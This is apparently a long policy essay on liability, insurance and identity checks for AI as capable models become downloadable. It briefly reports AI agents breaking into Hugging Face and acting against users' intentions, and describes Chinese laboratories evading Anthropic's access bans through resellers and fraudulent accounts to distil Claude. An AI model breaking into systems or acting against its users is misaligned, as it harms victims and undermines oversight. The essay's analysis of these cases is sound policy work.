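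Congress has not passed the AI LEAD Act. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a later draft that would also let people sue developers but would override state AI rules, which could be a problem for bills like the institute's. None of these bills does much about a criminal who runs a foreign model at home, because there is no American company involved to pay damages.

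### Europe's choice

European law makes a firm that sells a product liable for free components inside it. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the EU's revised product liability law, treats software as a product, whether customers download it or use it over the internet. American courts have not settled this question, although a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that a chatbot was a product. Under the directive, victims have to prove a defect but not carelessness, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to adopt the rules, which apply to products that reach the market after that date.

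Suppose the town is in Germany. The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity, and posting such software in a public repository does not by itself count as commercial. But supplying a free product can still be commercial, for instance if a company gives it away as part of a sponsorship campaign or in exchange for users' personal data. A laboratory that publishes weights to win customers for its paid service might therefore be liable, while a volunteer who publishes them as a hobby would not be.

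If the laboratory is exempt, the software company that put the laboratory's model into a commercial agent is liable for defects in the model. The start-up counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the model before selling it. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive also lets victims sue the product's importer or the manufacturer's EU representative. This works well for physical products such as toasters, which someone has to ship, but a file that people download directly from a foreign website may have no importer.

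The directive suits the alarm version much better than the break-in. Manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable misuse, but the directive's examples are a child and a machine operator who loses concentration, and a court would probably not treat a saboteur the same way. The victims would do better to argue that the agent lacked the security that the public is entitled to expect. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so the utility could not use it to recover the cost of its damaged equipment. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination.

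The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not foresee an agreement. People whose losses fall outside the product rules, such as victims of fraud committed with a downloaded model, still have to prove fault and causation under national law.

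## Does the threat of damages make companies safer?

Changing who has to pay for harm improves safety only if companies take more care when they expect to pay. Economists have looked for this effect in hospitals, factories and the medical device industry, and the results depend a good deal on who pays.

### Injuries that happen often

Childbirth offers some of the clearest evidence that liability can reduce injuries, because there are millions of births a year and hospitals record what goes wrong. Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod's *First Do No Harm?* (2008) used American birth records from 1989 to 2001 to study changes in states' malpractice laws. Complications of labour rose in states that capped damages for pain and suffering, and fell in states that limited joint and several liability. Although limiting joint liability helps defendants, it probably reduced complications because wealthy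 hospitals had been paying for their doctors' mistakes, and the change made doctors pay more of their own share. The ARCH Act's joint liability might likewise protect a careless AI developer if a richer one pays its damages.

Other research has found that lawsuits can increase accidental deaths. *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, 2007) also compared states, and estimated that laws limiting lawsuits between 1981 and 2000 were associated with about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, not counting traffic accidents. It suggests that lawsuits raise the price of things that keep people safe, such as medicines and safety equipment. I would not rely heavily on either result, because states that rewrite their liability laws may differ from other states in ways the comparisons don't account for. Both studies also concern accidents common enough to count, unlike AI catastrophes.

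### Work that moves to smaller firms

Some companies respond to liability by handing dangerous steps of production to small separate firms with few assets to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied occupational diseases that appear many years after exposure, a delay that gives companies time to make this change. Their regression analysis of small firms entering the American economy between 1967 and 1980 links the liability rules of the early 1970s to a substantial rise in the number of small corporations in risky industries. Economists who cite the work usually put the rise at about 20%.

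This evidence is indirect. Congress also created a federal workplace safety agency in 1970, and small firms may have expected less attention from its inspectors, which would have encouraged the same shift. The number of firms also doesn't show whether the work became more dangerous.

Other companies respond by growing. Gormley and Matsa (2010), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, studied firms whose workers had handled substances that scientists later found to cause cancer. These firms, especially those with weak finances, tended to buy large, unrelated businesses that generated a lot of cash. The buyers' share prices fell on the news, and the managers seem to have been protecting themselves more than their shareholders. The purchases left more money for future victims to claim but did not make the work safer.

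An AI company could shed liability risk by licensing its model to a start-up that sells the dangerous application. Once capable models are free to download, small firms can take up the risky work without such a deal.

### Suppliers that stop selling

Liability can also end a useful activity. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed. Many patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer and had far more money. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. These suppliers earned only a small part of their revenue from implants, and many stopped selling to makers of any kind of implant.

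Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the lawsuits' effect on patenting using all American medical device patents with application dates from 1985 to 1995. They compared implants with other devices, leaving out jaw and breast implants to see the effect on the rest of the industry. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. The lawsuits probably caused the fall, since the two groups had followed similar trends until then. American firms also cut back more than foreign implant makers, who could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that take no part in designing or making implants from liability, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but did not subtract the value of any injuries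 the lawsuits prevented.

However, more liability has often gone with more innovation. Galasso and Luo cite a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore, which found that large American firms that spent more on liability insurance in the 1980s also did more research. Galasso and Luo's own earlier work found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, perhaps because doctors then had less reason to buy safer equipment. Their *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* found that leading device makers launched fewer new products in categories where lawsuits had occurred, but did not slow their patenting.

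The implant case may be a better guide to AI than these averages. Galasso and Luo expect large suppliers to withdraw when harm is hard to predict and their customers are small firms that would go bankrupt if sued, and they name AI as a field where this could happen. A company that sells access to its model is this kind of supplier. Under heavy liability, it might refuse to serve medical start-ups but keep its office customers. Diffusion would reduce the effect on the start-ups because they could download another model, much as foreign implant makers could buy from other suppliers. But that model's developer might be beyond the reach of American courts.

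### Guns and the customer's crime

Guns are the closest precedent for a widespread product whose makers have been sued over their customers' crimes. Starting in 1998, New Orleans, Chicago and about thirty other cities and counties sued the industry, arguing among other things that manufacturers kept supplying dealers who sold to criminals. In 2000 Smith & Wesson, one of the largest handgun makers, made a deal with the Clinton administration to fit locks and hold its dealers to a code of conduct. Gun owners boycotted the company, the other big manufacturers did not follow, and its British owner sold it the next year for a small fraction of what it had paid.

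There is better evidence about gun dealers. In *Effects of Undercover Police Stings of Gun Dealers on the Supply of New Guns to Criminals*, Daniel Webster and colleagues (2006) studied cities where undercover police caught dealers making illegal sales and officials then sued them. The flow of new guns to criminals fell by about 46% in Chicago, but the results in Detroit and Gary were weaker. Because the stings and lawsuits came together, nobody can tell how much of the fall in Chicago was due to the threat of damages.

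Congress ended most of this litigation in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. The law bars most civil suits against gun makers and dealers over the criminal misuse of their products, and it required courts to dismiss pending suits. Victims can still sue a seller who hands a gun to someone obviously dangerous, or one who knowingly breaks a law on the sale or marketing of guns. Families of Sandy Hook school shooting victims sued Remington under the marketing exception and settled for $73 million in 2022. Remington was bankrupt by then, and its insurers paid. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against American manufacturers over guns that reached its drug cartels.

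The Chicago result suggests that liability works best on a seller who deals directly with the buyer. A company that sells access to an AI model does this, but a developer that publishes weights does not. Police can also use a gun's serial number to trace it to the dealer, whereas every copy of a model file is the same.

### Vaccines and the compensation fund

Congress protected vaccine makers too, but it gave injured people something in return. In the early 1980s many parents sued over brain damage that they blamed on the whooping cough vaccine, a link that later research did not support. Suits rose from one in 1979 to more than 200 in 1986. Manufacturers left the market, and for a time only one company distributed the vaccine commercially in the United States. By 1986 it charged more than $11 a dose and set aside about $8 of that for lawsuits.

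The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a fund that pays injured people without proof that anyone was careless. They also do not have to prove causation if their injury is on an official list and the symptoms began within a set time. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. People have to apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they cannot sue over a vaccine's design.

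Vaccine research did not suffer. According to Galasso and Luo, the economist Amy Finkelstein found that three policies encouraging vaccination, including the 1986 scheme, were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. In the 1990s a whooping cough vaccine with milder side effects replaced the old one, even though manufacturers by then faced much less risk from jury verdicts.

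Vaccines stayed safe without much threat of lawsuits because a regulator approves each one before sale and inspects the factories, and doctors must report certain injuries. American law has no comparable approval system for AI models. Gun makers got protection from lawsuits without such a system, since Congress has barred the federal consumer safety agency from regulating guns.

A fund for AI injuries would also be harder to run than the one for vaccine injuries. The government can list a vaccine's known side effects and collect the tax from a few manufacturers. Nobody has a similar list for general-purpose AI, and a tax on sales would raise nothing from a model that people download for free.

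### The chatbot suits

Within AI, the best evidence so far comes from lawsuits over chatbots and suicide. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, along with its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after long, intimate exchanges with the chatbots. The judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The parties later settled.

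In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family. Fortune (2025) reported that they also allege OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but did not end them. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

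A San Francisco court is now handling the Raine case together with similar cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts five deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, among the eight cases in the original request to combine them. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Lawyers filed four more suits in October. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that the families did not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

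Both companies changed their products before any verdict. Around the time Garcia sued, Character.AI announced pop-up messages directing users to a suicide helpline and new limits for minors. It introduced a separate model for teenagers two months later, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It launched parental controls about a month later and said it would start estimating users' ages.

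The timing suggests that the suits mattered, but other pressure was building too. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded information about chatbots and children from seven companies, including these two. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. Two senators then introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. A day later, Character.AI announced its own ban, citing news reports and questions from regulators. Meta, which did not face comparable suits over suicides, also retrained its chatbots to avoid discussing self-harm with teenagers after a Reuters investigation of its internal rules. I think the lawsuits made the problem public and sped up changes that regulators would probably have demanded later. It is not known whether the changes have prevented any deaths.

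A court has directly ordered at least one safety measure. In April 2026 a judge issued a temporary order requiring OpenAI to keep blocking the account of a man accused of using ChatGPT to harass his former girlfriend, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was possible only because the man used ChatGPT through OpenAI's servers.

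Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported debts of more than $50 million and an opening offer of $20 million from Disney for the company's assets. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company listed "potential litigation related liabilities" among the causes. But Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reported from the court papers that it had also been losing money heavily. Much like Vitek's patients, who turned to DuPont, future plaintiffs may therefore have to look to Google, which hired Character.AI's founders in a $2.7 billion deal shortly before Garcia sued.

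### From suicides to rogue agents

State governments have begun to use the same kind of litigation against other dangers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October, following one by Florida in June. The main charge is that OpenAI misled the public about how safe its products were. The states also cite the danger of AI agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions, and the break-in at Hugging Face. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

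These suits could extend liability to misalignment before it causes a disaster, and to behaviour inside the company as well as in its products. They also illustrate Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. The states' evidence on Hugging Face includes OpenAI's own admissions, and a company that sees this may decide to write less down. A law requiring developers to report such incidents would reduce that temptation, because they would then face a penalty for staying silent.

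### Which of these conditions survive diffusion

Damages seem to deter best when the defendant can pay, victims can trace the harm to it, and accidents are frequent enough that it expects to owe damages. OpenAI meets all of these conditions in the suicide cases. It is rich, its servers hold the conversations, and it has hundreds of millions of users. The Center for Humane Technology, whose staff advised the Raines' lawyers, reports in its *Litigation Case Study* that the complaint cites a tenfold increase in the warnings that OpenAI's systems raised about Adam's account.

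The spread of capabilities makes harm harder to trace and brings in more developers that cannot pay damages or that courts cannot reach. Accidents may well become more common as more people use capable models, but they would be spread over many developers and deployers, and each might see too few to change its behaviour.

Hospitals, banks and large software companies remain easy to find and sue whatever model they use, so the threat of damages should still influence how they choose and supervise models. That threat does much less to protect a teenager who talks to a modified model at home. The parents might find the conversation on the computer, but they would have no company's warnings to show a jury and might have no company to sue.

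## Can insurers price and reduce AI risk?

A company that expects few lawsuits, or that would go bankrupt before paying for a disaster, has little reason to fear damages. Insurance could change that, because the company would pay a premium every year whether or not anything went wrong, and the insurer would lose money if it misjudged the company's safety. Weil's plan for compulsory insurance relies on insurers to estimate each model's danger and refuse to cover the worst risks. Insurers have a mixed record of doing this with other new technologies, and many are now trying to avoid covering AI.

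### The insurer as a private regulator

Insurers can make customers safer by charging careful ones less and making every customer bear the first part of any loss. They can also inspect a customer's business, require precautions and refuse to pay customers who ignored them. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and they later funded crash tests for cars and lobbied for airbags.

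Refusing to insure an activity can stop it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) recounts how American and European sanctions cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil in 2012. Nearly all major oil ports turn away uninsured tankers, so Iran's exports fell sharply without anyone having to stop a ship.

But insurance can also make people careless, because somebody else will pay for the accident. Economists call this moral hazard, and it grows with the size of the policy. Insurance therefore reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh the carelessness the policy encourages.

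Trout (2025) reviewed evidence from many industries to answer the question in the paper's title, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Trout had earlier proposed a government fee on large training runs and now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents. The company did not fund the research, but it would benefit if governments followed the paper's advice.

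Insurance can improve a customer's precautions only if they were too weak already. Trout thinks the leading AI developers take too few precautions, partly because they could not pay for a large enough disaster. They are also racing each other for a market that may have few winners. Each pays the full cost of its safety research, while rivals get much of the benefit. A serious accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, so each company would like the others to pay for preventing one. Young companies also tend to neglect rare disasters, and the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

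Insurers also need an incentive to reduce risk. They give a few large policies much more attention than many small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insuring frequent, minor pollution sometimes increased it, while insuring oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made companies more careful. Mutuals, which their customers own, have the best record of preventing losses. An insurer without competitors also tends to invest more in prevention, since no rival can take the customers it has made safer.

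Insurers are bad at handling crime and harms that appear decades later, such as asbestos disease. They can also protect themselves by hiring good lawyers instead of making their customers safer. Under negligence, an insurer that covers a whole industry may prefer low safety standards, because courts judge each company against common practice. Trout therefore thinks insurance works better with strict liability, which leaves less to argue about in court. Ramakrishnan's comparison of negligence and strict liability omits this point, which favours Weil.

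### A narrow mandate

Insurers would not sell the policies Trout has in mind unless a government made AI companies buy them. A badly designed mandate might require thousands of developers and deployers to carry $100 million of cover each and let insurers exclude catastrophes. Insurers would then compete on price and make little effort to prevent losses. Google and Microsoft could each satisfy the law through a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent and has little independence from it.

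Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to carry insurance, and only for named catastrophes such as a critical infrastructure failure or a biological weapon attack. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of coverage from an insurer with a strong financial rating, and a captive insurer, which the developer itself owns, would not count.

Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year. A $300 million policy would then cost $18 million to $30 million a year, compared with at most $1.5 million for a typical cyber policy of that size. Probably nobody would sell cover much above $500 million. Trout would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual and insure each other. If they did not, the government would force insurers to provide the cover jointly. Either way, the country would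 have one specialised insurer dedicated to studying and preventing these disasters.

Even $2 billion is small compared with the disasters the policy would name. In the earlier example, removing a one-in-a-thousand chance of a trillion-dollar disaster was worth $50 million to a company worth $50 billion. The same precaution is worth only $2 million to an insurer that owes at most $2 billion.

The insurer's money therefore adds little to the company's own incentive, so Trout's case has to rest on the insurer's other advantages. The insurer is not racing to release a product, it must by law hold reserves against rare losses, and a mutual can pay once for safety research that all its members use. A specialised insurer might also fear that a single claim would ruin it, and so take more care than one would expect from the $2 million. These advantages are plausible but help only if the insurer can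 tell which companies are dangerous and which precautions work.

### What cyber insurance achieved

Insurers have faced a similar problem since the late 1990s, when they began selling policies against hacking. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that these policies did little to make customers more secure.

One reason was a lack of data, because most organisations had no duty to report attacks and kept quiet about them to protect their reputations. State laws required them to report breaches of personal data, so the early policies covered mostly those. Insurers judged each customer's defences with long questionnaires, which might show that a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. Insurers that wanted more intrusive checks risked losing customers to competitors.

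Insurers could not measure a customer's security, so they based most premiums on its revenue or industry. A company that improved its defences often did not get a lower premium. In 2019 and 2020, claims for ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, rose far beyond what insurers had expected. Insurers then doubled or tripled premiums for many customers.

Insurers also learned less from claims than they should have. The lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations of attacks sometimes kept findings from being recorded or shared, because plaintiffs could use them in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problem with AI, where the victim of an attack may never learn that AI was involved and experts agree even less about which safeguards work.

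Trout (2026) replied in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have since improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on basic requirements, such as two-factor authentication. AI systems are also cheap to test, unlike nuclear plants. Even a crude premium rises as a company grows, which discourages it from expanding a dangerous business too quickly.

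Trout's earlier article adds that cyber insurance has been profitable. Even in 2017, the year of the very costly NotPetya attack, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of premiums in claims. Trout blames the ransomware surge on the Covid pandemic, which moved office work into poorly protected homes, and notes that the ratio of claims to premiums later returned to its old level.

If the surge began in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff say, the pandemic cannot fully explain it. Profits are also weak evidence that customers became safer, because insurers can make money by excluding the worst losses, which Trout concedes cyber insurers did extensively. A premium based on revenue has the same defect Weil found in a tax on model size. Even CSIS, which wants insurers to act as regulators, concludes that cyber insurers priced risk without controlling it.

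Both sides agree that the first step is to make companies report incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff regret that the American government waited two decades to require this for cyberattacks. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

### Insurers retreat from AI

Most insurance coverage for AI agents is unintentional. More than 90% of insurers' potential payouts for agents' mistakes fall under policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). The paper's 37 authors include people from AIUC, other insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

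Insurers have started to remove cover for AI-related claims. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The trade magazine Carrier Management describes three versions, the broadest of which removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, filed a wider exclusion for claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because the other side's lawyer mentioned AI.

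More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from coverage, and regulators had approved over 80% of these requests by April 2026, according to CSIS. Insurers that get permission don't necessarily use it. AIG said it had no current plans to apply its exclusion, and a lawyer told Carrier Management in July that nobody would know how many insurers had adopted one until customers renewed their policies.

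CSIS may also be somewhat too gloomy. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private bodies to verify AI systems, paid for the CSIS report, which recommends such bodies. Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that the worries were exaggerated, because insurers were already paying some AI claims under existing policies and specialist cover would grow as it had for hacking.

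Some insurers offer specialist cover for AI risks. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, and found that insurers were mostly choosing which AI risks to cover, not withdrawing from them altogether. One product pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level, and others cover false statements by chatbots. The comparison uses insurers' public descriptions, so it doesn't show what they would pay.

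Coverage limits for AI risk are small. CSIS reports that Armilla covers a customer for up to $25 million and AIUC for up to $50 million. AIUC also requires customers to meet a safety standard and pass outside tests every quarter, which is roughly how a private regulator should behave. These limits would hardly matter to the largest developers. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, to settle a single copyright case, and is paying from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

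### Who pays when the vendor will not

AI developers also protect themselves through their contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other developers offer similar terms. If a clinic pays OpenAI $50,000 a year and an AI agent's mistake leads to a $5 million judgment against the clinic, the clinic could recover at most $50,000 from OpenAI. The main exception is copyright and similar claims, for which the big developers promise to defend their customers.

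The limit binds only the customer, so an injured patient can still sue OpenAI directly. But the clinic is usually easier to sue, and a small clinic cannot negotiate better terms with OpenAI. Customers who use free models have even less protection, since they have paid nothing and the licence usually disclaims all liability.

Clinics and other deployers therefore need insurance more as models spread, and they are the customers insurers can still find. A clinic's insurer can require the same tests of a downloaded Chinese model as of an American one, without knowing anything about the developer. If insurers widely adopt the new exclusions, they will give up this influence just as it becomes more useful. A legislature could prevent that by requiring AI cover in fields where insurance is already compulsory.

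Some victims have no contract with anyone involved. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could turn only to its own insurance. CSIS reports that security officers have since been advised to check how their policies define a "user", because a policy that defines one as an employee or contractor might not cover damage by a rogue agent.

### The nuclear model

People who want insurance to cover catastrophes often cite the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants without insurance, and insurers would not sell them enough. Congress responded with a scheme that has two layers of payment and caps the industry's liability.

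The first layer is ordinary insurance. The owners of each large plant must buy $500 million of cover per site from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. The requirement was $450 million until the start of 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society.

The industry funds the second layer. If an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers, the owners of every large reactor in the country have to contribute, up to about $158 million a reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts 95 reactors in the scheme, so this layer could raise about $15 billion. A surcharge could add about $7.9 million a reactor. Owners pay nothing into this layer until an accident happens.

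Suppose an accident costs $5 billion. The insurers pay the first $500 million, and the remaining $4.5 billion is split among the 95 reactors, at about $47 million each. A utility can therefore lose money because of a mistake at another company's plant, which gives utilities a reason to watch one another.

The law also simplifies compensation. It channels liability to the operator, so the operator's cover pays even if the maker of a faulty part caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, operators must give up most of their legal defences (Congressional Research Service, 2018). In return, the law caps the industry's total liability at more than $16 billion, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If the damage exceeds the cap, Congress has promised only to consider further help.

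Nuclear insurers seem to have understood their risk well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while the government's main estimate at the time was once in 20,000. According to Trout, a later review of actual accidents found the insurers closer to the truth. American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers who inspect the plants, and it charges more for those that do badly. Trout gives insurers a good part of the credit for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at American plants, but the NRC also licenses and inspects every plant, so it is hard to say how much the insurers achieved on their own. Inspectors also have time to understand a reactor because it changes little from year to year, whereas a leading AI model may be out of date before its first policy comes up for renewal.

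### A pool that anyone can leave

The nuclear scheme depends on full participation. Nobody can run a power reactor in the United States without a licence, and every large licensed reactor has to take part, so no utility can cut its costs by staying out.

A pool of today's leading AI developers could work in much the same way. If ten American companies shared a $15 billion layer, each would owe up to $1.5 billion. With five, each would owe up to $3 billion. They could afford it, given how much the biggest already spend on AI. But the pool depends on no one else having AI that could cause a catastrophe, and other developers are only months behind.

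If a pool of AI developers insured only accidents with its members' models, people harmed by a model downloaded from outside the pool would get nothing, and that model's developer would gain an advantage over the members by not paying for insurance. If the pool covered every AI catastrophe, victims would be compensated, but members would be paying for harm caused by developers they cannot inspect or expel. A foreign laboratory or an anonymous volunteer would pay nothing, however careless.

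Many countries have a similar arrangement for hit-and-run accidents, in which victims can claim from a fund that other motorists pay for through their premiums. This is a sensible way to compensate victims, but it does not make the missing driver more careful. Trout thinks compensation funds with flat contributions, such as the American fund for oil spills, encourage care less than any other form of insurance and are reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

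Channelling liability could make matters worse. Trout and colleagues mention a strong version, in which victims can sue only one designated party. This works for a nuclear reactor because the operator can always be found. But if a law channelled all liability for an AI model to an anonymous developer, victims would have no one to sue, because the law would also protect the software company or hospital that used the model. Any such law would need an exception that makes the deployer liable when the developer is out of reach, as the AI LEAD Act would do.

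A pool also depends on accidents happening one at a time. When one reactor fails, 94 others can still contribute. But according to the report by Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business uses of AI. A flaw in one of these models could produce thousands of claims at once. Leung and colleagues consider this the only AI risk that raises a truly new problem for insurers. Diffusion could help a little by spreading businesses across more models, but it would help less if the new models were modified copies of the same few downloadable models and shared their flaws.

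An insurance pool would also do little about criminal misuse of AI. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will always struggle to price or control it, and that insurance cannot replace the police.

### Where private money runs out

Private insurers could probably cover most ordinary losses from AI agents, such as deleted databases, wrong refunds and leaked customer data. Trout and colleagues think that policies worth billions of dollars could be available by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. They expect disasters costing in the low tens of billions to strain private insurers without exceeding what they can pay. They think private insurance is nearly impossible for losses above about $50 billion.

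Insurers' response to the terrorist attacks of September 2001 suggests that they may stop selling cover well before that point. They lost $32.5 billion on a risk they had not charged for, then quickly excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. Construction projects stalled because banks would not lend without cover. Congress had to promise to share future losses before insurers would return to the market. Trout notes that nuclear insurers have had almost seventy years to gain confidence, yet they offer little more cover per site than in 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

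The largest risks would therefore need public money. Trout and colleagues suggest layers like those for nuclear power, with insurers paying first, a mutual of AI developers next and the government last. CSIS gives $500 million as a possible size for the first layer and a few tens of billions for the second. Covid cost the United States around $16 trillion, so if AI helped someone start a pandemic on that scale, taxpayers would fund almost all of any compensation.

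A promise of public money can encourage carelessness. Some evidence suggests that the terrorism scheme has done so, because it works largely as a subsidy. Supporters of a similar promise for AI answer that governments rescue people after disasters anyway, so they may as well charge for it and set conditions in advance. A government could require developers to secure their model weights and accept inspections to qualify. Those conditions might prevent some disasters, but they would bind only developers who need the cover, and a foreign laboratory that publishes its weights does not.

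## Do identity checks work if the model can be downloaded?

Damages and insurance premiums influence companies that have something to lose, but they do little to deter criminals who want to break into a hospital's network or foreign laboratories that want to copy an American model. Supporters of know-your-customer rules hope to stop them earlier.

Once anyone can download a capable model, it matters whether the duty to check identities falls on the company that sells access to the model or the one that rents out computing power. An attacker with a copy no longer needs the developer's API but still needs chips to run it, and many attackers would have to rent them.

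### Checking who uses a model

AI companies mostly check their API customers by choice and decide how strictly to do it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) responds to Kapoor and Narayanan's point that an honest user and an attacker can make the same request. OpenAI decided in February to judge the customer as well as the request. Ordinary users get a model that refuses clearly malicious requests, and automated monitors look for suspicious activity. Users who verify their identity meet fewer obstacles, and security teams can ask for an invitation to use more permissive models. All users must still follow rules against writing malware, stealing data and testing systems without permission.

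In April OpenAI added more tiers to the programme, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Users who pass stricter verification now get stronger tools, and those in the top tier can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security questions. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, whereas Anthropic was then giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. OpenAI said the programme would grow gradually because it has to vet applicants.

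A hospital's security team has every reason to prove who it is. Finding the customers who lie is much harder.

### Twenty-four thousand fraudulent accounts

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese laboratories gained access anyway, through the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Stout mentions. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The laboratories mainly wanted to copy Claude's skill at coding and using software tools.

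The laboratories bought access from resellers, who spread the traffic over many accounts on Anthropic's own service and on other companies' cloud platforms. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller opened another.

The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach, and many of the prompts looked harmless individually. Anthropic found the laboratories by comparing accounts. Hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same prompt, tens of thousands of times in all. Some accounts shared payment methods, and technical data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic then told other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities what to look for, although it decided for itself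 what to share.

Monitoring therefore worked better than the check at sign-up, but it did not stop a determined customer quickly. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Fraud by a laboratory does more damage than ordinary evasion because it can give everybody else the ability sooner. A criminal who gets past an identity check gains only their own access, but a laboratory can train a model on the answers and publish the weights, which anyone can then use without a check. Anthropic adds that such a copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. So even if a check stops most customers, three laboratories that get past it can shorten the time it keeps the others out.

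How much shorter is uncertain. Anthropic attributes a significant part of the laboratories' progress to copying, but it competes with them and uses the episode to argue for chip export controls. DeepSeek accounted for under 1% of the exchanges, so copying Claude probably mattered much more to MiniMax than to DeepSeek.

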